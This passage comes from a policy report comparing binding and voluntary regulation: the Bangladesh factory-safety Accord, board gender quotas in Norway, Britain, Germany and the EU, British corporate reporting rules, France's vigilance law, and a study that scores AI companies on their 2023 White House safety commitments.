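The Accord's uneven results also suggest that the contract had some effect. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) found dramatic gains in building safety, which the contract covered in detail, but found that union growth had stalled again. A University of Sussex brief (2025) reports that brands' pursuit of low costs continued to hurt prices and wages. If brands had just become more responsible after the disaster, wages and prices might have improved too. However, public pressure alone might also have concentrated on buildings, because it was a building collapse that had made the news.

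The figures do not show a higher repair rate under the contract than under the Alliance. The contract probably did make at least two lagging brands pay, and it may also have raised standards at the Alliance, an effect that comparing the two programmes would hide.

*The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) found that the Accord also made much more progress on safety than the Sustainability Compact, an agreement between governments to improve labour rights and factory safety. It also found that the Bangladeshi government and factory owners resisted the Accord's efforts to give workers more power, because they feared losing control over a large and cheap workforce. As a private contract, the Accord could get around weak state inspection, but the government could still obstruct it.

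### Renewals up to 2026

When the first Accord expired in May 2018, nearly 200 brands signed a three-year successor. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, was due to take over in 2021. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reports that unions and campaigners warned the council would not impose the same binding duties on individual brands. After an extension, brands and unions signed a new international agreement that kept those duties, while the council carried out the inspections.

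The International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023) kept this division. Brands must still require suppliers to make repairs, ensure the work is affordable and eventually drop suppliers that refuse. The 2013 contract covered building, fire and electrical safety, and the new one adds boilers. The highest annual fee fell from $500,000 to $250,000, partly because factory owners now share the costs. The owners' share of the council's operating budget rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025 and 2026.

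Factory owners, brands and unions also have equal numbers of seats on the council's board. This may make repairs more acceptable in Bangladesh, where owners had complained about being excluded, but it also gives the inspected companies some control over the inspectors. By contrast, the 2013 contract put a chief inspector independent of factories, brands and unions in charge of inspections. Brands and unions kept some protection because their steering committee can withdraw its support from the council.

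The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed, more than had signed any earlier version. These brands buy from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ more than 3.4 million people. Unions have used similar agreements elsewhere, including one against gender-based violence in Lesotho's garment factories (LSE Business Review, 2019).

More than a decade after the first inspections, hundreds of factories have yet to fix all the hazards that inspectors found, as the International Accord acknowledges in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The statement adds that brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal. The Pakistan agreement renews automatically until the end of 2029, according to the International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements*, but the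 2023 Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026 unless the parties extend it.

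## Quotas and targets for women on company boards

Women on company boards are much easier to count than safety repairs in Bangladeshi factories. European governments have also pursued similar targets through binding laws, a statute without penalties and voluntary appeals, so board rules are a good test of how much legal force matters.

| Country | Target | Legal force | If a company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
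| Norway, from 2006 | About 40% of each sex | Binding | Dissolution, after warnings |
| Spain, from 2007 | 40% of each sex by 2015 | A recommendation in a statute | No penalty |
| Britain, from 2011 | 25% women, then 33%, then 40% | Voluntary, with a later duty to explain | Publicity |
| Germany, from 2015 | 30% of each sex at the largest companies; others choose their own target | Binding | A seat stays empty under the 30% quota; no penalty for missing a self-set target |

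Board rules cost unusually little to obey, because a company can often comply by choosing a different person for a seat it was going to fill anyway, whereas a chemical plant may have to buy new equipment to meet a safety rule.

### Norway's conditional law

Norway's government announced in February 2002 that it planned a quota, and parliament passed the law in December 2003. It covered public limited companies, the legal form a company needs to list on the stock exchange. The law would bind them only if they failed to reach the quota voluntarily by 1 July 2005.

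Companies therefore knew which rule they would face and when, so this was an unusually clear case of regulatory threat. The main employers' confederation started the Female Future programme to train women for boards and management, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. But Statistics Norway's *Long way to go before 40 per cent target is reached* (2005) found that only 17 percent of companies met the requirement for directors chosen by shareholders on the test date. The law took effect on 1 January 2006 and gave companies two years to comply.

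The table combines yearly shares from Institutt for samfunnsforskning (2011), a Norwegian social research institute, with compliance rates from Statistics Norway and Eurofound's *Most companies fulfil female board representation quota* (2008).

| Year | State of the law | Women on boards | Companies meeting the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Government announces a quota | 6% | – |
| 2004 | Passed, but conditional | 9% | – |
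| 2005 | Test date on 1 July | 12% | 17% (1 July) |
| 2006 | Binding, with two years to comply | 18% | 17.5% (1 January) |
| 2007 | Second year of the transition | 25% | – |
| 2008 | Deadline has passed | 36% | 78% (1 January) |
| 2009 | Fully in force | 40% | – |

The share of women on boards doubled from 9 to 18 percent under the threat of a binding law, then doubled again in the law's first two years. The threat changed behaviour, but it led few companies to meet the quota. The rise to 18 percent may also overstate the threat's effect. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Does Mandatory Board Gender-Balancing Reduce Firm Value?*, note that companies in which the state owned a large stake were among the first to appoint more women. Those companies may have been following the state's wishes as an owner.

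The threat probably did not achieve more because the government would judge about 500 companies together, so each company could free-ride on the others. The binding law applied to each company separately.

The quota also carried an extreme penalty, since Norwegian law allows a company without a lawful board to be dissolved. A company in breach first received a notice and had a month to correct the problem. *Does mandatory gender balance work?* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2013) reports that no company had been dissolved for missing the quota. In the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, the fine *F* was the loss of the whole company, while *C* was the cost of replacing one or two directors. An authority could also detect a breach by reading a list of names, so the threat of dissolution could work without being carried out.

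Companies still looked for the easiest way to comply. The quota was rounded to whole people, so a six-member board needed three women but a five-member board needed only two. Eckbo and colleagues found that the share of companies with five-member boards rose from 26 percent in 2001 to 43 percent in 2008, while the share with four or six members fell from 37 to 19 percent. The average board size stayed at five.

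### Companies that escaped the quota

The quota did not apply to private limited companies. A listed company could not become one without leaving the stock exchange, but an unlisted company needed only a two-thirds shareholder vote. Bøhren and Staubo followed non-financial companies that existed when the law passed and did not later merge or fail. By the time the law became binding, 51 percent of these companies had become private limited companies.

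If all of these companies left to avoid the quota, the compliance figures greatly overstate what it achieved. Suppose 100 companies have boards of equal size. Half of them change legal form while women hold 10 percent of their seats, and the other half reach 40 percent. Official figures would show 40 percent because they count only the companies still covered, but women would hold 25 percent of the seats across all 100.

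Bøhren and Staubo give two main reasons to think the quota led companies to abandon the public limited form. The number of public limited companies fell in Norway relative to Denmark and Sweden, which had similar legal forms but no quota. The companies that left also had a lower average share of women on their boards, at 10 percent compared with 20 percent for those that stayed.

Eckbo and colleagues dispute the second point. Boards were adding women every year, and companies that kept their legal form stayed in the data for the later years, so their average share of women would have been higher even if the quota had driven nobody away. When they compared 264 unlisted companies within the same year, those that needed more women were no more likely to change form. They suggest that many of the companies that did change had given up plans to list on the stock exchange.

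That result does not rule out avoidance either. Around four in five companies fell short of the quota in 2005, so the quota could have pushed nearly all unlisted companies towards the exempt form, and a comparison within each year would miss an effect they all shared. In Kilden's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023), the management professor Cathrine Seierstad says few companies named the quota as their main reason for changing form, though companies might not have wanted to admit it. The number of public limited companies in Norway kept falling long after the deadline, from 517 in early 2008 to about 226 in 2025, so other causes must have mattered too. Some companies probably left because of the quota, but 51 percent is best read as an upper limit.

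Norway has since extended the quota to larger private limited companies, which largely prevents companies from avoiding it by becoming private. Companies with revenue above 100 million kroner had to comply by the end of 2024, and the Brønnøysund Register Centre's *New rules for gender balance on boards* lists later deadlines for smaller ones. But the quota doesn't apply to boards with only two members.

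Journalists at the Norwegian business newspaper E24 checked how companies responded by downloading the names and sex of directors from a commercial database and applying the law's thresholds to each board (Ro, Lea and colleagues, 2026). A month before the first deadline, 49 percent of the companies had too many men. By May 2025, 570 companies had complied by shrinking their boards, in most cases from three members to two. One board went from six men to two, while the owner of another company complied by appointing his wife and three children.

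By November 2025, about 900 of the 11,000 companies covered (roughly 8 percent) were still in breach. The penalty was again dissolution, but the checks had large gaps. Auditors should have refused to approve the accounts of companies with unlawful boards, but many evidently did not. The company register checked a board only when its members changed and the company had ticked a box saying the quota applied.

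Most companies complied despite these gaps. Some may have done so because it was the law, and others because it took little effort or because they did not know how weak the checks were. After E24's journalists contacted them, several companies in breach said they would fix their boards, which suggests that better monitoring would have caught many of those that did not comply.

### Spain's recommendation and Britain's annual count

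In 2007 Spain set a 40 percent target by statute, with no penalty for companies that missed it. *Do ‘soft law’ board gender quotas work?* (Mateos de Cabo, Terjesen and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the EU's first "soft" quota, which recommended that large companies reach the target by 2015 and offered an incentive to those that did. The target was as precise as Norway's, but *Does a “soft” board gender quotas policy work?* (Conde-Ruiz, García and Yáñez, 2019) calls the increase in women on Spanish boards a "dismal improvement".

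Britain started with a voluntary target when the government-backed Davies Review of 2011 asked large listed companies to reach 25 percent women on their boards by 2015. Glass Lewis' *Gender Diversity on the Boards of the FTSE 350* (2026) lists two later targets, 33 percent by 2020 and 40 percent by 2025. Reviewers publish an annual count covering all companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Stock-exchange rules now also include the 40 percent target on a comply-or-explain basis, so a company must meet it or publish its reasons for falling short.

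Women held 9.5 percent of FTSE 350 board seats in 2011 and 43 percent when City AM published *Record number of women appointed to FTSE 350 boards*. IAS Plus' *FTSE Women Leaders review publishes 2024 update report* (2024) ranks Britain second in the world at 42.1 percent, behind France, which has a quota, at 44.7 percent. FTSE 350 companies reached an average of 40 percent about three years early, and none still had an all-male board.

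The reviewers count every company in the index, including those that never supported the target, so the British figures avoid the selection effect found in studies of the American pollution programmes. But there is no similar group of British companies without a target to compare them with, and some of the increase would probably have happened without the target.

British companies also had reason to fear a law. The Davies Review warned that the government might impose one if they made too little progress, and the European Commission proposed an EU-wide quota in 2012, while Britain was still a member. But this threat cannot explain all of the progress. Britain left the EU in 2020, and the FTSE Women Leaders Review (2026) reports that the share of FTSE 350 companies meeting the 40 percent target then rose from 40 percent in 2021 to 69 percent. The comply-or-explain rule, introduced during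 those years, put a new kind of pressure on companies as the threat of a law faded.

A voluntary target with an annual public count therefore seems to have done more in Britain than a statutory target without penalties did in Spain, at least in the Spanish law's first decade. The British companies were larger and better known than many of those the Spanish law covered, which made publicity more effective. In the decision rule, *R* could outweigh *C* because the reputational loss was visible every year and easy to avoid.

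However, women's share of board seats took about twelve years to rise from 9.5 to 40 percent in Britain, compared with seven years to rise from 6 to 40 percent in Norway. Nearly a third of FTSE 350 companies still miss the target, and the average reaches 40 percent only because others exceed it. Norway's law did not allow one company's surplus to offset another's shortfall.

### Germany's self-set targets

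A 2015 German law requires about a hundred of the largest listed companies to have at least 30 percent of each sex on their supervisory boards, which oversee the executives. If such a company appoints a man to a seat that should go to a woman, the appointment is void and the seat stays empty. A much larger group of companies must set their own targets for the supervisory board, the management board and the two levels of managers below it.

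The duty to set a target is binding, but the law originally let a company with no women on its management board choose zero, and many did. A company that chose zero complied fully as soon as it published the figure and could not miss its target afterwards, which makes this an extreme case of compliance without additional effect. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, obligation was high, but the law left the content to the companies.

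A self-set target could still have some influence, because publishing a zero may embarrass a company and shareholders can hold a company to a target of 25 percent. In 2021 Germany began requiring companies that chose zero to explain why. It also required the largest listed companies with more than three executives to have at least one woman and one man on the management board. By October 2025 women made up 26 percent of executive directors at Germany's largest listed companies, according to *Gender balance in business and finance 2025*, a report by the EU's gender equality institute (EIGE). Only the Netherlands and Latvia had a higher share. This is consistent with the fixed requirement having worked better than the self-set target, though both applied at many of these companies.

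### The EU directive of 2022

The EU adopted its own rule in November 2022, ten years after the Commission proposed it. Large listed companies had until 30 June 2026 to make each sex at least 40 percent of their non-executive directors, who supervise a company without running it, or 33 percent of all directors. The directive calls for "dissuasive penalties" and exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves landmark rules to boost gender equality on corporate boards*.

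The directive is less strict than its percentages suggest, because it mainly requires companies below the target to recruit directors transparently, and the penalties mostly concern that process. Under Luxembourg's version, companies must take measures "with the aim of reaching that target", according to Dechert's *The Clock Is Ticking on Gender Representation for Luxembourg-Listed Company Boards* (2026). A company could do so and still miss the target without breaking the law.

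Many governments were late as well. They had until 28 December 2024 to write the directive into national law, but EIGE found a year later that five were still working on it and two had reported no measures. Another six had waived some of the requirements because they already had suitable laws. In Poland, only about one in ten covered companies met the requirements as the deadline approached, according to Poland Insight's *EU Directive Pushes for More Women on Corporate Boards*.

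In October 2025, eight months before the directive's deadline, women made up 38.2 percent of non-executive directors in the EU's largest listed companies, according to EIGE. Their share had risen by an average of 1.8 points a year in the decade before the directive and by only 1.1 points a year in the three years after it. Companies do not seem to have rushed to comply before the deadline. The slowdown does not show that the directive held back progress, because countries close to balance had little left to gain and several of those furthest behind had not yet passed a law.

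Eight EU countries had binding quotas before the directive: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal. By a simple average of EIGE's national figures, women held 42.9 percent of non-executive seats in those eight countries and 29.5 percent in the other nineteen. Some countries with softer measures did as well as those with quotas, including Ireland (48.0 percent), Spain (46.4) and Denmark (43.3). Of the two countries that had reported no measures under the directive, Latvia had 33.3 percent and Cyprus had 8.9.

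Countries with and without quotas differ most clearly in their lowest shares of women on boards. Among the eight quota countries, Greece had the lowest share, at 34.9 percent, while five countries without quotas were below 20 percent. Binding quotas seem to have mattered most for countries that would otherwise have lagged. Similarly, under Britain's voluntary target, the average rose but some companies lagged.

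EIGE's figures cover only the largest listed companies, which attract the most attention. TU Graz's *Not all countries are ready for the EU Directive* used 2024 data from a different database and found that only countries with the most progressive quotas met the EU's requirements. Soft measures may therefore look better in EIGE's figures than they would across all the companies the directive covers.

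### Whether quota countries were already moving faster

The selection effect can also arise among countries, since those that pass quotas may be those where women were already advancing quickly in business.

Norway offers a good comparison because its quota covered public limited companies, while most private limited companies stayed outside it until the end of 2024. Both groups had the same voters and the same supply of qualified women. The industry ministry, Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet, reports that women's share of board seats at private limited companies rose from 15 percent in 2004 to 17 percent in 2009. At public limited companies, it rose from 9 to 40 percent over the same years.

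Most private limited companies are tiny, so they are an imperfect comparison, but size does not seem to explain the gap. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *Women on the board of directors*, women held only about 20 percent of board seats at the largest tenth of limited liability firms in 2023. Companies that changed form to escape the quota added all-male boards to the comparison group, but too few did so to change its average much.

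There is no equally clean comparison for the rest of Europe, but women's share of executive jobs gives some indication. Most quotas either do not cover these jobs or let companies comply by appointing women to non-executive seats. If a general advance of women in business explained the high shares in quota countries, those countries should also have many women executives. EIGE's figures for October 2025 show that this need not be so:

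| Country | Rule before the EU directive | Women among non-executive directors | Women among executive directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Binding quota | 50.7% | 7.4% |
| Ireland | Voluntary targets | 48.0% | 10.5% |
| Estonia | No quota | 14.6% | 23.3% |

In Italy, women hold half of the seats that count toward the quota and very few of the others. Building an executive career takes decades, while recruiting an outside director takes only months, so some of this gap would exist even if attitudes had changed. But a general advance for women cannot easily explain why Italy leads Estonia by 36 points on the first measure and trails it by 16 on the second. Ireland has almost the same pattern as Italy without having had a quota, which suggests that companies focus on the positions a target counts even when the target is voluntary. In Norway, women held 44.1 percent of the board seats at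 public limited companies in 2025 but 10.6 percent of the general manager posts, according to Statistics Norway's *Board and management in limited companies*.

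## Corporate reporting in Britain under a voluntary code and under a statute

Britain's comply-or-explain rule on women directors applies a method the country has used for corporate governance generally since the 1990s. Most large listed companies follow nearly all of a governance code that they are free to depart from. Meanwhile, many companies have ignored a statutory requirement, in the Modern Slavery Act 2015, that they need only publish a statement once a year to meet.

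### A voluntary code with a compulsory explanation

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which sets out how a listed company's board should work. The 2024 version has 41 provisions. A company may depart from any of them, but the listing rules require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons, as Flockhart explains in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*.

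For example, the code says that a chair should normally leave within nine years of joining the board. A company may keep a chair who has served for twelve years, but a binding rule requires it to report this and explain why. The FRC cannot make the company replace its chair. Shareholders judge the explanation, and if they find it inadequate, they can question the board or vote against directors.

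Supporters think this flexibility makes companies follow the spirit of the code. The 2005 working-paper version of *Corporate governance in the UK* contrasts the code with American law, which critics expect to encourage box-ticking and leave no room for sensible exceptions. In 2015 Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, said the method allowed "more demanding standards than can be done through hard rules" (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). Skjærseth and colleagues found that the North Sea declarations were also ambitious partly because they were not binding.

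Compliance with the code is high. Bischoff said that 94 percent of companies met all the provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton examined 216 FTSE 350 annual reports in 2025 and found that 31 percent of the companies did not comply in full. In the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), 39 of 100 sampled companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before.

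The recent figures look worse than the 2014 figure mainly because a single departure is enough to count against a company. If each of the 39 companies had departed from two provisions, the sample as a whole would still have followed 98 percent of the provisions.

The jump from 25 to 39 is harder to interpret. It came in the first year of reporting under the new code. The review also assessed small companies separately for the first time, and they departed only slightly more often than others. The FRC does not regard the number of departures as a problem, since a company that departs for a good reason and explains it is using the code as intended. The count does not separate these companies from those whose standards are slipping, so the explanations matter more.

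### Explanations that few people read

The explanations have been a weak point for decades. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that did not comply often gave standard explanations that could have come from any company. The FRC (2024) asked for better explanations and urged investors and the firms that advise them on voting to help. Two years later, it found that some explanations gave the reason for a departure from the code, the risks and what the company was doing about them, but the quality was still inconsistent.

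The listing rule can force a company to give a reason for departing from the code, but a rule requiring a good reason is much harder to write. Comply or explain leaves shareholders to judge the reason, and they may not have time. A former investor at Standard Life Investments argues in IoD's *From principles to prosperity* that the big index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them. The same article says that any departure from the code still risks angering shareholders and the press.

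If that is right, a company may find it safer to adopt a provision that does not suit it than to write an explanation that nobody will read. Companies would then lose reputation for any departure from the code, whether or not their reasons were good. Compliance would be high, but it would not be the thoughtful kind that supporters hope for. However, the article is one investor's case for replacing comply or explain, and the rise in departures in 2026 suggests that companies fear them less than it implies.

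Most of this evidence also comes from what companies write about themselves. Flockhart mentions past concerns about companies that reported full compliance when they had not achieved it. The FRC complained in its 2026 review that reports too often described what a board had discussed or decided but not what changed as a result.

Some signs suggest that the code affects what companies do as well as what they write. Provision 29, which makes boards more accountable for risk management and internal controls, applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. More than half of the companies sampled by FRC (2025) mentioned it, and 92 of the 100 in the 2026 sample reported preparing for it. Without the code, they probably would not all have reviewed their controls at the same time, but reported preparations are not evidence that the controls improved.

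### Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act covers companies that do business in Britain and have a yearly turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish an annual statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. A company that has taken no steps can comply in full by saying so, much like the German companies that set themselves a target of zero women.

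The Act suggests six topics for the statement but does not require any of them. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* notes that the Act also sets no deadline for publication, and that nobody had taken enforcement action under it by the summer of 2026. The only remedy is an injunction, a court order that a minister can request, according to Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026).

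Even regular use of that power would have been a weak deterrent. An injunction would order a company to publish the statement it should have published already, so a company could wait for one and lose little except legal fees. The fine *F* in the decision rule was therefore close to zero, whatever the chance of enforcement.

The Home Office commissioned an independent review of the Act, which reported in 2019. Its interim report, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, estimated that more than a third of eligible firms were not complying. Businesses and campaigners broadly agreed that the causes were the lack of enforcement and penalties, and confusion about what the law required.

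A stricter count from the same year put compliance far lower. CEO Review's *2019 Modern Slavery Act update* reports that the monitoring service TISCreport found only 8.7 percent of organisations in scope met the minimum criteria. The Act's formal requirements include a director's signature and a link on the company's home page, so a serious statement can fail for lacking either one. TISCreport also sells companies software for checking their statements, so it has an interest in finding faults. The two figures are compatible because an organisation can publish a statement without meeting every requirement.

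The duty did lead companies to publish statements, even though nobody enforced it. TISCreport had statements from more than 12,000 companies to assess, and most of these would probably not exist without the Act. That is an effect on publishing, though, and BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* says that research has found little impact even on how open companies are about their supply chains, because so many statements are poor or missing.

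A binding listing rule backs the governance code, and the code covers listed companies, which shareholders, analysts and journalists watch. Section 54 also covers thousands of private companies that few outsiders pay attention to. Because of these differences, the comparison does not show that voluntary codes work better than statutes.

Large listed companies seem to do better under section 54 too. *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) reports that a coalition of 70 institutional investors with £19.3 trillion in assets uses benchmarks to judge modern slavery statements. One such benchmark, by the investment firm CCLA, found more companies complying with the regulation, but *UK companies must do more to tackle modern slavery, CCLA benchmark shows* (The Tablet, 2025) reports that they were not going beyond compliance. Investors can easily check whether a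 statement exists and covers the right topics, but they can't tell from it whether a supplier's workers are free to leave, which even paid auditors inside a factory may miss.

### Fines for missing statements

On 30 June 2026 the government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which contains the first substantial changes to section 54. The Bill had passed the Commons and reached the Lords by 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It would make the six suggested topics compulsory, extend the duty to public bodies and require organisations to file their statements with a central service. Ministers could also make regulations to fine organisations that don't comply up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

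Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026) explains that a company would have to disclose any listed step it had not taken and give its reasons. Section 54 would then work much like the governance code, except that it would carry a fine.

The fine would probably get more companies to publish. For the smallest company covered, even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would be an expected loss of £10,000, which may well exceed the cost of writing a basic statement. Investigating suppliers in several countries would cost far more than that, and the company would not need to do so to comply. BIICL likewise expects more statements but little improvement in their content. Experience with the governance code also suggests that content would improve little, since the FRC is still asking for better explanations more than twenty years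 after the period that Arcot and colleagues studied.

The government's estimates do not suggest a large change in conduct either. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Impact Assessment* (2026) puts the direct net cost of the whole Bill to business at £0.2 million a year. Spread over 12,000 companies, that is about £17 each. This excludes anything companies choose to spend on checking their suppliers, but it shows how little the duty itself requires. The assessment puts no monetary value on the benefits of the reporting changes.

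The estimate may be unreliable. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) rated the assessment "not fit for purpose", a rating that applies to the analysis, not the policy. EIN's *RPC gives 'red', 'not fit for purpose' rating for two measures* reports that the committee, an independent government adviser, found the assumptions behind the reporting costs insufficiently explained and wanted the Home Office to show why its approach was better than the alternatives.

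One alternative is to require companies to act on the risks they find. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told Parliament on 4 November that a government review had found the British framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". Reynolds (2026), in *Responsible Business Conduct*, promised a law requiring businesses with turnover above £350 million to identify, assess and address human rights abuses in their supply chains. A regulator could order goods made with forced labour off the market in Great Britain if the company had not met these duties.

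Reynolds gave no date beyond "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) calls for a timetable, a regulator with enough resources and meaningful consequences for companies that fail to comply. It also notes that the US administration had cited Britain's weak safeguards to justify new tariffs, so the government had commercial reasons to act as well as evidence that reporting was not enough.

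### The French duty of vigilance

France has had a stronger law than Britain since 2017, and CCLA (2025) lists France, Germany and Norway among the countries that set higher standards. The French law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries. Each company must publish a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must include a map of the risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a way for people to report concerns, and a system for monitoring results. The company must also carry out the plan, just as frontier developers must carry out the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish.

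| | UK governance code | Section 54 | French vigilance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must do | Disclose departures and give reasons | Publish a statement, which may say it has done nothing | Write, publish and carry out a plan |
| Precision | 41 provisions, all optional | Six suggested topics | Five required parts, with no measure of how much is enough |
| Who can act on a poor document | Mainly shareholders | A minister, through an injunction | Unions, campaigners and others with a legal interest, through the courts |

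Anyone with a sufficient legal interest can give a company formal notice that it is breaking the law. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, with a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The French parliament had added fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect because the duties were too vague to support a punishment. A legislature that wants to fine companies may therefore have to define their duties more precisely.

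Litigation has been slow. Campaigners sued the oil company Total in October 2019 over a project in Uganda and Tanzania, and the parties spent about two years arguing over which court should hear the case. In February 2023 a Paris court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, partly because the claims had changed since the formal notice, so the court never ruled on whether Total's plan was adequate.

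The first ruling on the content of a plan came in December 2023, more than six years after the law passed. A union had sued the postal company La Poste over the treatment of undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The court ordered La Poste to map its risks more precisely, base its supplier checks on that map, and consult unions about its alert system. But it refused to order the specific protections for subcontracted workers that the union had requested. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2025.

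Under section 54, nobody could have achieved what the union did, because a vague statement is lawful and only a minister can go to court. But the union mainly won a better plan and better procedures, which do not show whether the subcontractors' workers are better off. Other French companies may have improved their checks to avoid being sued, just as the Accord's arbitration cases may have influenced other brands, but the number of lawsuits cannot show how many companies did so.

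### Mine safety in financial reports

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) measured conduct directly in an American study, *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. They examined a rule that Congress passed in 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The rule required companies that report to the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so the rule did not make any new information public.

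The study compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the financial regulator. Both groups had the same safety laws and inspectors. After the rule took effect, citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies gave up some output for safety and did not just improve their paperwork.

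Companies report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. The timing raises a more serious doubt. The company that owned Upper Big Branch was publicly listed, so the disaster may have drawn more attention to other listed mining companies than to private ones even without the rule.

Christensen and colleagues attribute the effect to greater awareness of the safety records, and found signs that it came partly through stock market reactions. Investors who would never have searched a government database could now find a mine's violations in the same document as its profits, and executives knew that investors would see them there.

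The mining rule had advantages that section 54 lacks. Inspectors produced the citation figures, and investors could compare them between companies and over time, as they could with the Toxics Release Inventory. A modern slavery statement is a company's own description of its efforts. Investors also had a financial reason to care about a dangerous mine, because inspectors could stop production by ordering miners out. Forced labour at a distant supplier may cost shareholders nothing unless a regulator can take the goods off the market.

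## AI companies' pledges to governments

Most of the evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from the companies themselves, as it does with modern slavery statements. Leading developers made pledges to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. No authority can enforce these pledges. In June 2026, the US government used a binding order against one developer, which can be compared with the pledges.

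### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

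The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text instead covered models more powerful than each company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. The commitments don't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored every company on all 30. They split the promise on outside reporting, for example, into one indicator for whether a company rewards people who find weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour and another for whether its existing rewards for finding software bugs cover AI systems.

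Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published themselves, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous abilities and misuse | 35% |
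| Information sharing | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |
| Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking | Make AI-generated audio and images recognisable | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
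| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision. The paper also reports an average of 23 percent for the commitment to protect weights, because its table gives Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the eleven zeros.

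The 92 percent score for watermarking is too high. Eight of the companies received full marks because they did not make models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. Leaving out their 32 watermarking scores lowers the average across all the commitments from 53 to 50 percent.

### What the scores can show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept that part of its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting called for companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. But at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators for weight security, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more.

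High scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed GPT-4o's internal testing through in one week. Wang and colleagues did not count journalism, so a report like that could not lower a score. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

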